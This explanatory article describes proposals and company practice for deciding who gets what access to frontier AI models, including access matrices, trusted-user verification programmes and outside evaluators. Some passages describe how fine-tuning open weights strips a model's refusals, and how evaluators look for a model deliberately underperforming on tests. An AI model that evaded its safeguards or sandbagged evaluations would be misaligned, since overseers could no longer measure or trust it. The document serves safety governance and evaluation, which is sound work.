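# The proposal that AI safety frameworks include procedures for model access decisions

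## What the 2024 paper proposed

A Responsible Access Policy (RAP) is an AI company's written procedure for deciding who may use one of its models, in what form, and when to withdraw that access. Kembery and Reed (2024) coined the term in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*. They wrote for companies that build frontier AI models. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines these as general-purpose models at the cutting edge of capability, typically large language models. Several of these companies had already published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Kembery and Reed proposed that safety frameworks also set out how a company makes decisions about access.

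### Safety frameworks and the ways of opening a model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one that September. By March 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that took effect a month before Kembery and Reed's paper sets capability thresholds. Anthropic names in advance a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or nuclear weapon, and then tests new models for it. If the tests cannot rule out the capability, Anthropic must either strengthen its protections against misuse and theft of the model or restrict the model's release. These thresholds concern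 what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who has access to the model and how much they can do to it.

A developer can give outsiders access to a model in several ways. With a chat interface, people type questions on a website or in an app and read the replies. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send inputs to the model and collect its outputs, which is called sampling, so a business can build the model into a product. Some developers add a fine-tuning API, through which the customer supplies new data, the developer trains the model further on it, and the customer queries the changed version. In all these cases, the model stays on machines the developer controls. A developer can instead publish the weights, the learned numbers the model uses to compute its outputs. Anyone can then download a copy, run it in private, retrain it and pass it on, and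 the developer cannot recall the copies.

Toby Shevlane named the controlled approach in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, people interact with an AI system at arm's length, on the developer's terms. The developer must limit what users do with the system and stop them from getting around the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI kept the model and let researchers and companies query it through an API. It banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could watch for violations and cut off offenders. OpenAI could also withdraw the model if it turned out to cause serious harm.

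Shevlane also suggested two refinements that point towards the later proposal. Developers could give researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial customers get, and they could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit, since OpenAI was making those decisions by itself. Structured access thus already allowed for different users to have access on different terms. Kembery and Reed also wanted a public procedure for choosing those terms.

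### The vocabulary

Kembery and Reed define a *model aspect* as anything about a model that a developer might share, including components such as code and weights, and broader information such as training data or sample outputs. An *access style* is a way of making an aspect available to a user, with any permissions or restrictions attached. Inspecting the weights and modifying them are different access styles for the same aspect. Chat and fine-tuning are also access styles.

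The list of styles draws on *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, in which Bucknall and Trager asked what access outside researchers need for different kinds of safety research. Their answer relied on a taxonomy of system access and on the principle of "minimally sufficient access", under which researchers get, through an API, only the access they need to do the work.

An *access regime* is the full set of access styles that a developer grants across all of a model's users. In Kembery and Reed's example, a company gives an AI safety institute (a government body that tests models) the weights, trusted researchers fine-tuning access through an API, and the public a chat interface. Only the institute receives the weights, so it makes little sense to call the model simply open or closed, and the arrangement's effect on society depends on all three grants.

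### What a Responsible Access Policy contains

Kembery and Reed want a RAP to include, at a minimum, a process for testing what a model can do under different styles of access, a process for assessing the risks that different categories of user present, and clear pre-commitments about when the company will grant or revoke a type of access for a particular group. They divide these pre-commitments into general commitments and specified procedures.

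The general commitments hold for whatever model comes next. A company could promise to:

- release no access style without a clear safety case, meaning an argument from evidence that the release is safe enough;
- evaluate the access styles of its frontier models with the various user groups in view;
- keep reviewing its decisions, for or against a given regime, as uses and technology change.

The proposed procedures govern "roll-forward", extending an access style to a group, and "roll-back", withdrawing it. The company would write down its evaluation protocols, including the significance levels that results must meet. It would describe how it assesses what each group does with the model and what the group would lose if its access changed. It would also explain how it uses this evidence to decide, and name who is responsible for the decision. Kembery and Reed set no significance levels and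 draft no sample clause, so a company that adopted their proposal in full would still have to write most of the policy.

Kembery and Reed say evaluators should compare a model's capabilities under chat, secure fine-tuning and open weights, giving priority to chemistry and biology, cyber operations and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help). Evaluators should also check whether an access style makes it easier to get round safeguards and produce disinformation or sexual abuse material. User groups differ in their goals, money, time and skill at drawing capabilities out of a model, and estimates of what they can do with it become outdated as people get better at writing prompts and as software that gives models extra tools spreads online. Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a trial period in which a group uses the model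 through a secure API under close monitoring.

The 2024 paper acknowledges that modelling malicious users is harder. It advises companies to work with governments on this and to avoid definitive statements when the evidence is thin. It calls for the most caution with downloadable weights, because a company cannot roll back copies that other people hold. Withdrawing an access style also harms people who built their work on it, and the company might have to ease that burden.

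Kembery and Reed would have a company document the policy at several lengths: a long version for staff, a medium-length summary online, and a short memo on critical issues for government decision-makers. For a particular decision, such as offering fine-tuning to the public, the company would write a long report covering the evaluations, the expected risks and benefits, and the circumstances that would change its mind. It would also publish a short document in the style of a model card, the fact sheet that developers publish with a new model. The definitions of "research organisations", "trusted third-parties" and "public" need to be precise enough for an outside watchdog to notice a breach. Kembery and Reed warn that without such definitions, RAPs might weaken support for legislation without improving how access is governed.

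### The Access Assessment Matrix

Kembery and Reed propose a table to make the decisions legible. Its rows are four user groups: governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are four access styles: chat interface, sampling API, fine-tuning API, and download of the weights. The company shades each of the sixteen cells on a scale from strong evidence that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, through a need for further research, to evidence that the harm might outweigh the benefits. Kembery and Reed label the ratings in their sample table hypothetical.

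The public row shows how much access the evidence supports giving the widest audience, from chat up to a download, and the fine-tuning column shows which groups could safely retrain the model. An access regime is a choice of cells. In the example regime, the government gets the weights, trusted researchers get fine-tuning access, and the public gets chat.

Once a company allows public download, every group has the weights and can fine-tune the model at will, so the company's decisions for the other fifteen cells of the table no longer have any effect.

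The sample table also has no row for the company's own employees, and each of its cells holds only one rating. Kembery and Reed want separate evaluations for biology and for cyber operations, so a company would need a table for each domain or a rule for combining the results.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had published a similar table in December 2023. Its paper, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, set categories of risk against a gradient of access. Kembery and Reed's table lists users instead of risks. This suits a company deciding on a release, but the table doesn't show which danger led to the rating.

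### The argument for it

Kembery and Reed's case comes down to three premises.

1. Badly set access does harm whether it is too loose or too tight. Loose access can help users remove a model's safeguards or design attacks on them, can spread unsecured copies across the world for good, and leaves decision-makers knowing less about how people use the model. Tight access can delay safety research, keep the public from useful applications that add little risk, and concentrate power over advanced AI.
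2. Companies will not necessarily decide well by default. They have little evidence on how much risk a given access style adds for a given audience. Their frameworks contain no procedure for the decision. Their incentives may also point the wrong way, since the regime that attracts the most paying customers could be one that helps malicious users.
3. Governments and industries that rely on AI need to know what access they can expect in future. Published policies would let outsiders audit the rules, improve them and dispute them openly, and would let companies copy good practice from each other.

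The argument from harm depends on bad access decisions being harmful and on companies being likely to make them. Kembery and Reed say that RAPs would be worth adopting on grounds of predictability even if bad access decisions added no risk, or if most companies were already well placed to govern access.

### What company frameworks said in 2024

Kembery and Reed judged that access decisions at frontier companies were often ad hoc, opaque and poorly supported by evidence. They drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and on public remarks by Meta's chief executive.

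Anthropic did best in Kembery and Reed's comparison. In October 2024 the company had described its plans for protecting more dangerous models with four layers of defence, the outermost being "access controls". Ordinary users would get the standard safeguards. For special cases such as safety testing, Anthropic was building a "tiered access system", in which it would vet partners on their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, then adjust the safeguards for those who passed. Kembery and Reed found this encouraging, although Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding.

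Their review cites that web page but omits some relevant clauses in the policy itself. For any model that needed the stronger protections, Anthropic required itself to set criteria for when it could share a version with reduced safeguards with "trusted users", and to demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that its safety tests might be impossible to pass if it released the weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning. The policy also mentioned possible tiered access for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic had therefore already tied risk to both the style of access and the type of user, which is more than Kembery and Reed credit it with. A narrower version of their complaint still holds, because the policy required criteria without stating any, and none of Anthropic's models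 at the time needed the stronger protections.

OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 18 December 2023. Kembery and Reed object that OpenAI discussed restricting dangerous models to trusted parties in it without saying what makes a party trusted. OpenAI (2025) still used the idea in a summary of the framework for the Paris summit of February 2025, where it listed "restricting access to trusted users" as a form of containment, meant to limit the risks that come from possession of a model. It listed refusals and usage monitoring separately, as deployment measures.

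Kembery and Reed fault OpenAI and Google DeepMind for not addressing how a model's risk category might change with the style of access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the company would stop open-sourcing its models if their capabilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible, but Meta had published no procedure for making that judgement.

### Publication and the companion paper

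Kembery and Reed wrote the paper as fellows of ERA, a Cambridge programme for research on the risks of frontier AI, which funded the work. They posted the first version on 15 November 2024 and described it as a paper of the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The workshop had not accepted it, and the revised version includes an erratum and an apology.

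The workshop listed a related paper under Kembery's name, the December 2024 companion piece *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*. In it, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson widen the subject from a company policy to a research field, "Model Access Governance", which would study who should have what styles of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. Their list of access groups includes the developer's own staff. They are also wary of the popular picture of a spectrum from closed to open, because it suggests that risks and uses grow in step with access, which nobody has shown.

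Kembery and colleagues show less trust in companies than the RAP paper does. They doubt that industry has the information or incentives to govern access responsibly, and they want governments to consider writing good access practice into law. They make recommendations to four kinds of organisation, with a timetable for each.

| Addressee | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators | Within 6 months: test how access styles change dangerous capabilities and resistance to attacks on safeguards | 12 months: compare expert and novice users at different levels of resources | 18 months or more: study long-run trends that bear on irreversible releases |
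| Frontier companies | 6 months: extend safety evaluations to different access styles | 12 months: publish full access policies with criteria for roll-forward, roll-back and non-release | 18 months or more: support research on access regimes, such as incident reporting |
| Governments | 6 months: help national institutes evaluate access risks | 12 months: investigate effects on the wider AI ecosystem | 18 months or more: consider regulation, and help for people who lose access |
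| International bodies | 12 months: host discussions to build consensus among member states | 24 months: discuss national requirements for companies | 36 months or more: discuss shared commitments and verifiable agreements |

Counted from the paper's appearance, the schedule gave companies until about the end of 2025 to publish full access policies.

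## Why the kind of access changes the risk

Kembery and Reed want companies to test a model separately under each kind of access. This is worthwhile only if the kind of access really affects what people can do with the model. Much of that effect follows from how each kind of access works.

### What users can change and developers can undo

| Access style | What the user can change | What the developer can see | What the developer can undo |
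|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The wording of requests and any files supplied | Every request and reply | Almost all of it: the developer can close the account, tighten the filters or replace the model |
| Sampling API | Also the software around the model, the tools it can call and the number of attempts | Requests and replies, but often not the person behind them | The same, though customers' products may stop working |
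| Fine-tuning API | Also the behaviour of a private version of the model | The training data and all later use | The same, and the developer can delete the private version |
| Download of the weights | Everything, including the safeguards | Only what users choose to publish | Nothing, except to stop offering the file |

The kind of access mainly affects what a developer can do after release. A developer can't take back answers a model has already given, even through a chat interface. But if someone finds a new way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for all users at once, while downloaded copies stay as they were. Methods for getting more out of a finished model also keep improving. In the version of its policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic treats six months' worth of such improvements as grounds for reassessing a model. If the model's weights are public,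 the reassessment might come too late to matter.

The same policy contains two kinds of test, and the kind of access matters only to the second. In the first, Anthropic measures what a model can do. It assumes that an attacker might steal the weights or defeat the safeguards, so it tests a version without safety training and with some fine-tuning. If the model might be over the danger threshold, Anthropic must then show that attackers "with realistic access levels" are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic kept its 2024 footnote warning that open weights or unmoderated fine-tuning could make a test impossible to pass. The warning applies only to the second test, because fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

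This suggests that a company could save work by testing the worst case first, instead of filling in all sixteen cells of Kembery and Reed's matrix. If the model isn't dangerous even when a capable attacker has the weights, more restricted styles of access shouldn't be dangerous either, at least for the harm in question. The company would need to compare styles only if the worst case looks bad.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

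OpenAI tested the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models, in August 2025, before it published the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss further on biology and another on hacking, and compared both with the released model.

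They also compared them with three open models from other developers and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it. The threshold was OpenAI's "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

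In biology, the extra training made a large difference on some tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained version beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points more than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

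In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to the end of refusals and to better web browsing. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped with the puzzles. The risk that open weights add therefore depends heavily on what the safeguards were blocking, which can differ by subject. This supports Kembery and Reed's request for separate evaluations in biology and cyber operations.

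Owning a copy of the model also lets an attacker keep trying unobserved. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published source code for flaws, but making them against a live system would probably expose the attacker.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model did not reach High in either field, even after the hostile training. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI then released the weights. Weeks earlier, it had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology and ran on its own servers. In practice, OpenAI was already holding open-weight releases and hosted products to different standards.

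The study has limits. OpenAI ran it on a model it hoped to release. The training data were fairly small, the tools were basic, and some scores were uncertain by several points. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. They also didn't test a fine-tuning API with screened training data, the case where a company choosing between access styles would most need numbers. They modelled only one well-equipped attacker, so their results can't fill in the rows of a matrix that distinguishes between groups of users.

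### What outside evaluators can learn

Deeper access also has benefits, most clearly when outsiders check models for dangerous capabilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these evaluators' access into three levels. The ERA fellowship supported both this paper and the 2024 one, and Kembery and Reed commented on it, so it extends their thinking more than it independently tests it.

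At AL1, or "black-box" access, evaluators send the model requests and read its responses before release. They can also query a version without refusals, switch the filters off and read the model's written reasoning. This lets them tell a model that can't do something from one that won't. Evaluators who have to wait for the public version often can't tell the difference, because the safeguards interfere. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible requests, so the result depends on how well they choose and word them.

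AL2, or "grey-box" access, also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They can use those probabilities to estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without asking the same question hundreds of times. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses, giving a firmer upper limit on what the model can do.

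At AL3, "white-box" access, evaluators can also examine and alter the model's internal states as it works, and look there for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers have used such methods on open models to find harmful behaviour that had been missed in tests using only questions and answers. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted these methods on a closed model.

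The time allowed also matters, because an evaluator with very little time can't make much use of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues specify at least twenty business days for the first two levels of access and more for the third. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a week or less.

The deeper levels also carry more risk for the developer. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and access to its internal states makes it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk and could provide AL2 now. They base their case on earlier research and public accounts of company practice. They don't measure how many dangers each level would help find, so a company can't yet tell how much safety it would gain by moving from one level to the next.

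Evaluators can get white-box access without downloading the model, by working through a special API or on the company's premises while the weights stay on its servers. Kembery and Reed's definition covers this, since they list inspection of the weights as an access style. But their matrix has no column for it between a fine-tuning API and a full download.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels in its own matrix, which was developed with the help of 39 experts and three workshops. Some participants worked at frontier AI companies. Google supported the project, though the paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

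Hurel and colleagues present a matrix of eight types of access and eight risks. The types of access range from sending queries to reaching the computers that run the model. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, escape from the safeguards and accounts that stay open after the work is over. Most cells contain a rating of low, medium or high and a brief explanation of how the harm would happen. Unlike Kembery and Reed's table, the matrix shows which risk each rating refers to.

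But it leaves out much that Kembery and Reed wanted. It covers only closed models and one kind of user, the outside evaluator, and it has no rating for benefits. Many of its risks are losses to the developer, such as stolen trade secrets, while Kembery and Reed were mainly concerned with harm to society. A company could use it to decide how to protect a model during an evaluation, but not whether the public should have a fine-tuning API.

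The ability to modify a model's internals has the worst ratings, with four "high", which fits the view that fine-tuning is riskier than querying. But not every risk rises as access deepens. For escape from the safeguards, Hurel and colleagues rate ordinary queries "high" and read-only access to the internals "medium". This is partly because they define "high" as being a main route for the attack, and people usually get round safeguards by sending queries. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the doubt Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson raised about a simple scale from closed to open. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and base them on published research, known incidents and expert judgement, so they don't replace the measurements Kembery and Reed asked for.

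### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two products that Anthropic released in November 2026 are a harder case for the matrix. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations with a beneficial use in either field can apply for Mythos. The two cost the same.

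Kembery and Reed's definition of an access style covers this difference in safeguards, because it includes whatever permissions and restrictions come with the access. But their matrix has only one cell for the public's use of a sampling API, even if a company sells both versions through it. The best rating might be right for Fable and the worst for Mythos. The company could split the column by level of safeguards, but it would probably have to split it again by subject, since Anthropic runs separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity.

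Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, notes that the capabilities of Mythos also power Claude Security, a product open to all its enterprise customers. These customers benefit from the less restricted model but cannot query it directly. The definition covers this kind of access too, but the matrix again has no column for it.

The pair also gives some idea of how much safeguards limit users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced the arrangement, Anthropic explained that Fable passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the queries were harmless. The rate probably varies widely between users, since a security researcher would trigger the filter far more often than a novelist.

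The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cites a more direct comparison from Anthropic's results for the 5.1 pair. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos, although their weights were identical. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is one benchmark and one interpretation of it, but it compares the same model under two kinds of access.

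Anthropic assessed the risk of the worst case, Mythos 5.1, which was the less restricted version. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so any public release depended on the safeguards.

### If open models soon catch up

Restrictions like these may not matter for long. If an equally capable open model appears a few months later, anyone Anthropic turned away can download it instead. Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher, estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026) found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On that estimate, a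 company that withheld a new hacking capability in November 2026 could expect to see it in an open model by about June 2027.

Developers who publish weights can take precautions only before release. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model at the top of Raschka's comparison. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology.

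The objection also becomes more persuasive each time a developer acts on it, because the next company can point to one more open model when it argues that its own adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way without any single large step, and they advise developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

A delay of six months can still be useful to defenders. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and reports that its models have helped such groups secure critical software. Once defenders have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an open model that can find the same flaw does much less harm. The benefit depends on how quickly users install fixes, which the model's developer doesn't control.

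The case for delay is weaker in biology. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the same cyber capabilities might help defenders as well as attackers, but it saw no clear reason to expect defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to keep pace. A few months' delay in biology mostly postpones the danger, unless governments and companies use the time to prepare for biological attacks. Wallace and colleagues also recommend investing in this preparation.

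## Who counts as a trusted user

Kembery and Reed want companies to profile each group of users by its goals, skill, time and resources. The last three affect how much a group can do with a model, but they don't distinguish defenders from attackers. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems to find weak points, needs much the same skills as a criminal hacker. The two differ in their goals, which a company can't observe directly.

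A company may call a user "trusted" because it believes that the user means well, that the user can prevent others from using the access, or that the user's work requires it. A user can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A hospital's security team may have good intentions and still have its password stolen. A bank with excellent security may have no use for a tool that writes attack code. Kembery and Reed's profile covers intentions, and they ask companies to assess users' needs, but they don't discuss how well users protect their accounts. The companies that now run trusted access programmes give account security a lot of attention.

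### Project Glasswing

At first, Anthropic chose the users itself. On 7 April 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was giving a group of technology and cybersecurity firms a preview of Claude Mythos, its most advanced model, which was still unreleased. Anthropic named eleven partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and wanted them used for defence first.

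In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most partners, could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic therefore selected mainly by need, measured by the damage an attack on the partner would do. New partners also had to meet its security requirements before they got the model, but the announcement doesn't list those requirements.

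By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) gives Anthropic's later count of 129,000 flaws found between April and July, 33,000 of them high-risk. These figures include flaws whether or not they were fixed, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck. It also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools, far more than a company can choose by hand.

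### Anthropic's verification programmes

The Cyber Verification Program takes applications instead. Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, and the programme relaxes those blocks for people who pass its checks. It had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic introduced three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The conditions below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

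| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| What applicants must show | Identity, and a description of their work | Also a professional record or an established security programme | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
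| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An established testing firm can apply for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or report. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

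These checks establish who applicants are and what they have done before. A firm that has given its name and has a reputation to lose is probably less likely to misuse the model, but the checks can't establish what an applicant plans to do, so Anthropic also monitors approved users. It requires them to let it keep their data, and by default it has people review automated safety flags. Some organisations have an exemption from data retention that they can use for internal work. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

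Defense Access requires multi-factor login and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also require a login method that resists phishing. The two higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for most of these requirements. Its software can enforce some account settings by keeping access off until they comply, but it can't confirm a background check. The October change loosened the model's safeguards (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*), but users have to accept tighter controls on themselves in return.

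The new tiers also absorbed Project Glasswing. According to 정, its members moved to Specialized Access without a separate procedure, while new applicants go through vetting with the US government. An organisation that passed the October test could therefore have the same access as one that does the same work but received it because Anthropic had picked it months earlier.

Approval in cybersecurity doesn't extend to biology, and Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in all three cyber tiers. In August 2026, Anthropic was still setting up its life-sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists had to use its less capable Opus models, because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. A company that follows this practice has to specify which field it trusts a partner in.

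### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak Access and divides into Blue and Red tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply to use its most advanced models for security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI may ask about their cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work they plan to do and the account they expect to use. It then weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Applicants can't tell from this list how much each factor counts or what would be enough to pass. Anthropic gives applicants much more guidance by listing the documents it accepts for its Red Team tier.

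The last factor also differs from need. A small charity may need help securing its website, even if helping it does little for anyone else's security, while the maintainer of widely used software could protect millions of people. A company with limited reviewer time has good reason to take the maintainer first, but the charity may then have to wait even though nobody doubts its intentions.

OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government identity document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since 1 September 2026, these users have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Anyone who doesn't comply goes back to standard access. This is a simple form of roll-back, and users know the condition in advance and can meet it by themselves.

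Organisations that join also take on financial risk. Under OpenAI's contract terms, a customer must cover the damages and legal costs that OpenAI owes to others if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the rules. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, though government bodies that can't legally accept such a clause are exempt. This gives customers a strong reason to guard their accounts, even where OpenAI can't inspect them. It may also put off smaller organisations that couldn't survive a large claim. On its application form for businesses, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, OpenAI says it expects the checks, combined with its existing protections, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it.

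For biology, OpenAI checks an applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and whether the research fits the institution's mission. It wants to separate credible users from people "without a legitimate scientific need". Its related *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI therefore relies on the institution to vouch for the researcher, which seems reasonable for work that mostly happens in laboratories. Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, whereas both companies' cyber programmes accept individuals.

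### The US government's trusted partners

Besides the company programmes above, the US government has created its own group of trusted users. On 2 June 2026, the White House published an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel from the same month, developers can voluntarily give the government thirty days of early access to certain models before release, ahead of any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

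Hurel argues that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels used in place of technical ones, because neither specifies what the holder can do with the model. A partner might be able to send it questions, retrain it or inspect its weights. In the 2024 paper's terms, the order names user groups but not their access styles. According to press reports in September 2026, companies did not know how partners were selected.

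Hurel doesn't object to early government access in itself. She compares the order with the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, or appoint independent experts to do so. Those powers are in a published law, so a company can read them and argue about their limits. She also asks whether thirty days is the minimum a cybersecurity review needs or just the period the parties could agree on, and whether the government can use the model only for the capability under review. The same questions would be useful for any group covered by a Responsible Access Policy.

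### Outside evaluators

Evaluators have an unusual claim to access because part of their job is to find what the company has missed or would prefer not to publish. A company that picks its own evaluators has an incentive to trust the agreeable ones. The level of access evaluators should get is also poorly defined. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants at a May 2026 event found no shared working definition of "sufficient and appropriate access" for evaluators. It also points out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "appropriate access" without defining it.

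Two companies have since embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

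A company with the right to redact a report has good reasons to keep its methods from competitors, especially when METR also works at one of them. But a reader who sees a gap can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. It would help if evaluators could always state that the company had cut something and whether the cut affected their conclusions.

Some people in AI safety want to extend this kind of access well beyond a few evaluators, giving outside safety groups about the same access to models as the companies' own staff. Their main reason is speed, because staff can study a new model and use it in their research before the public sees it. Groups that wait for the release start later and have to work around the model's safeguards. As AI does more of the research, the gap between insiders and outsiders could grow, which would make it harder for outsiders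 to check the companies' claims.

Security is the most serious objection. Every additional group with deep access gives thieves another target, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than an AI company. The RUSI study of evaluators' access found that existing arrangements had security weaknesses and no common framework, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Someone also has to decide which groups count as safety groups, and a company could favour friendly ones. A group whose research depends on early access may hesitate to criticise the company that provides it.

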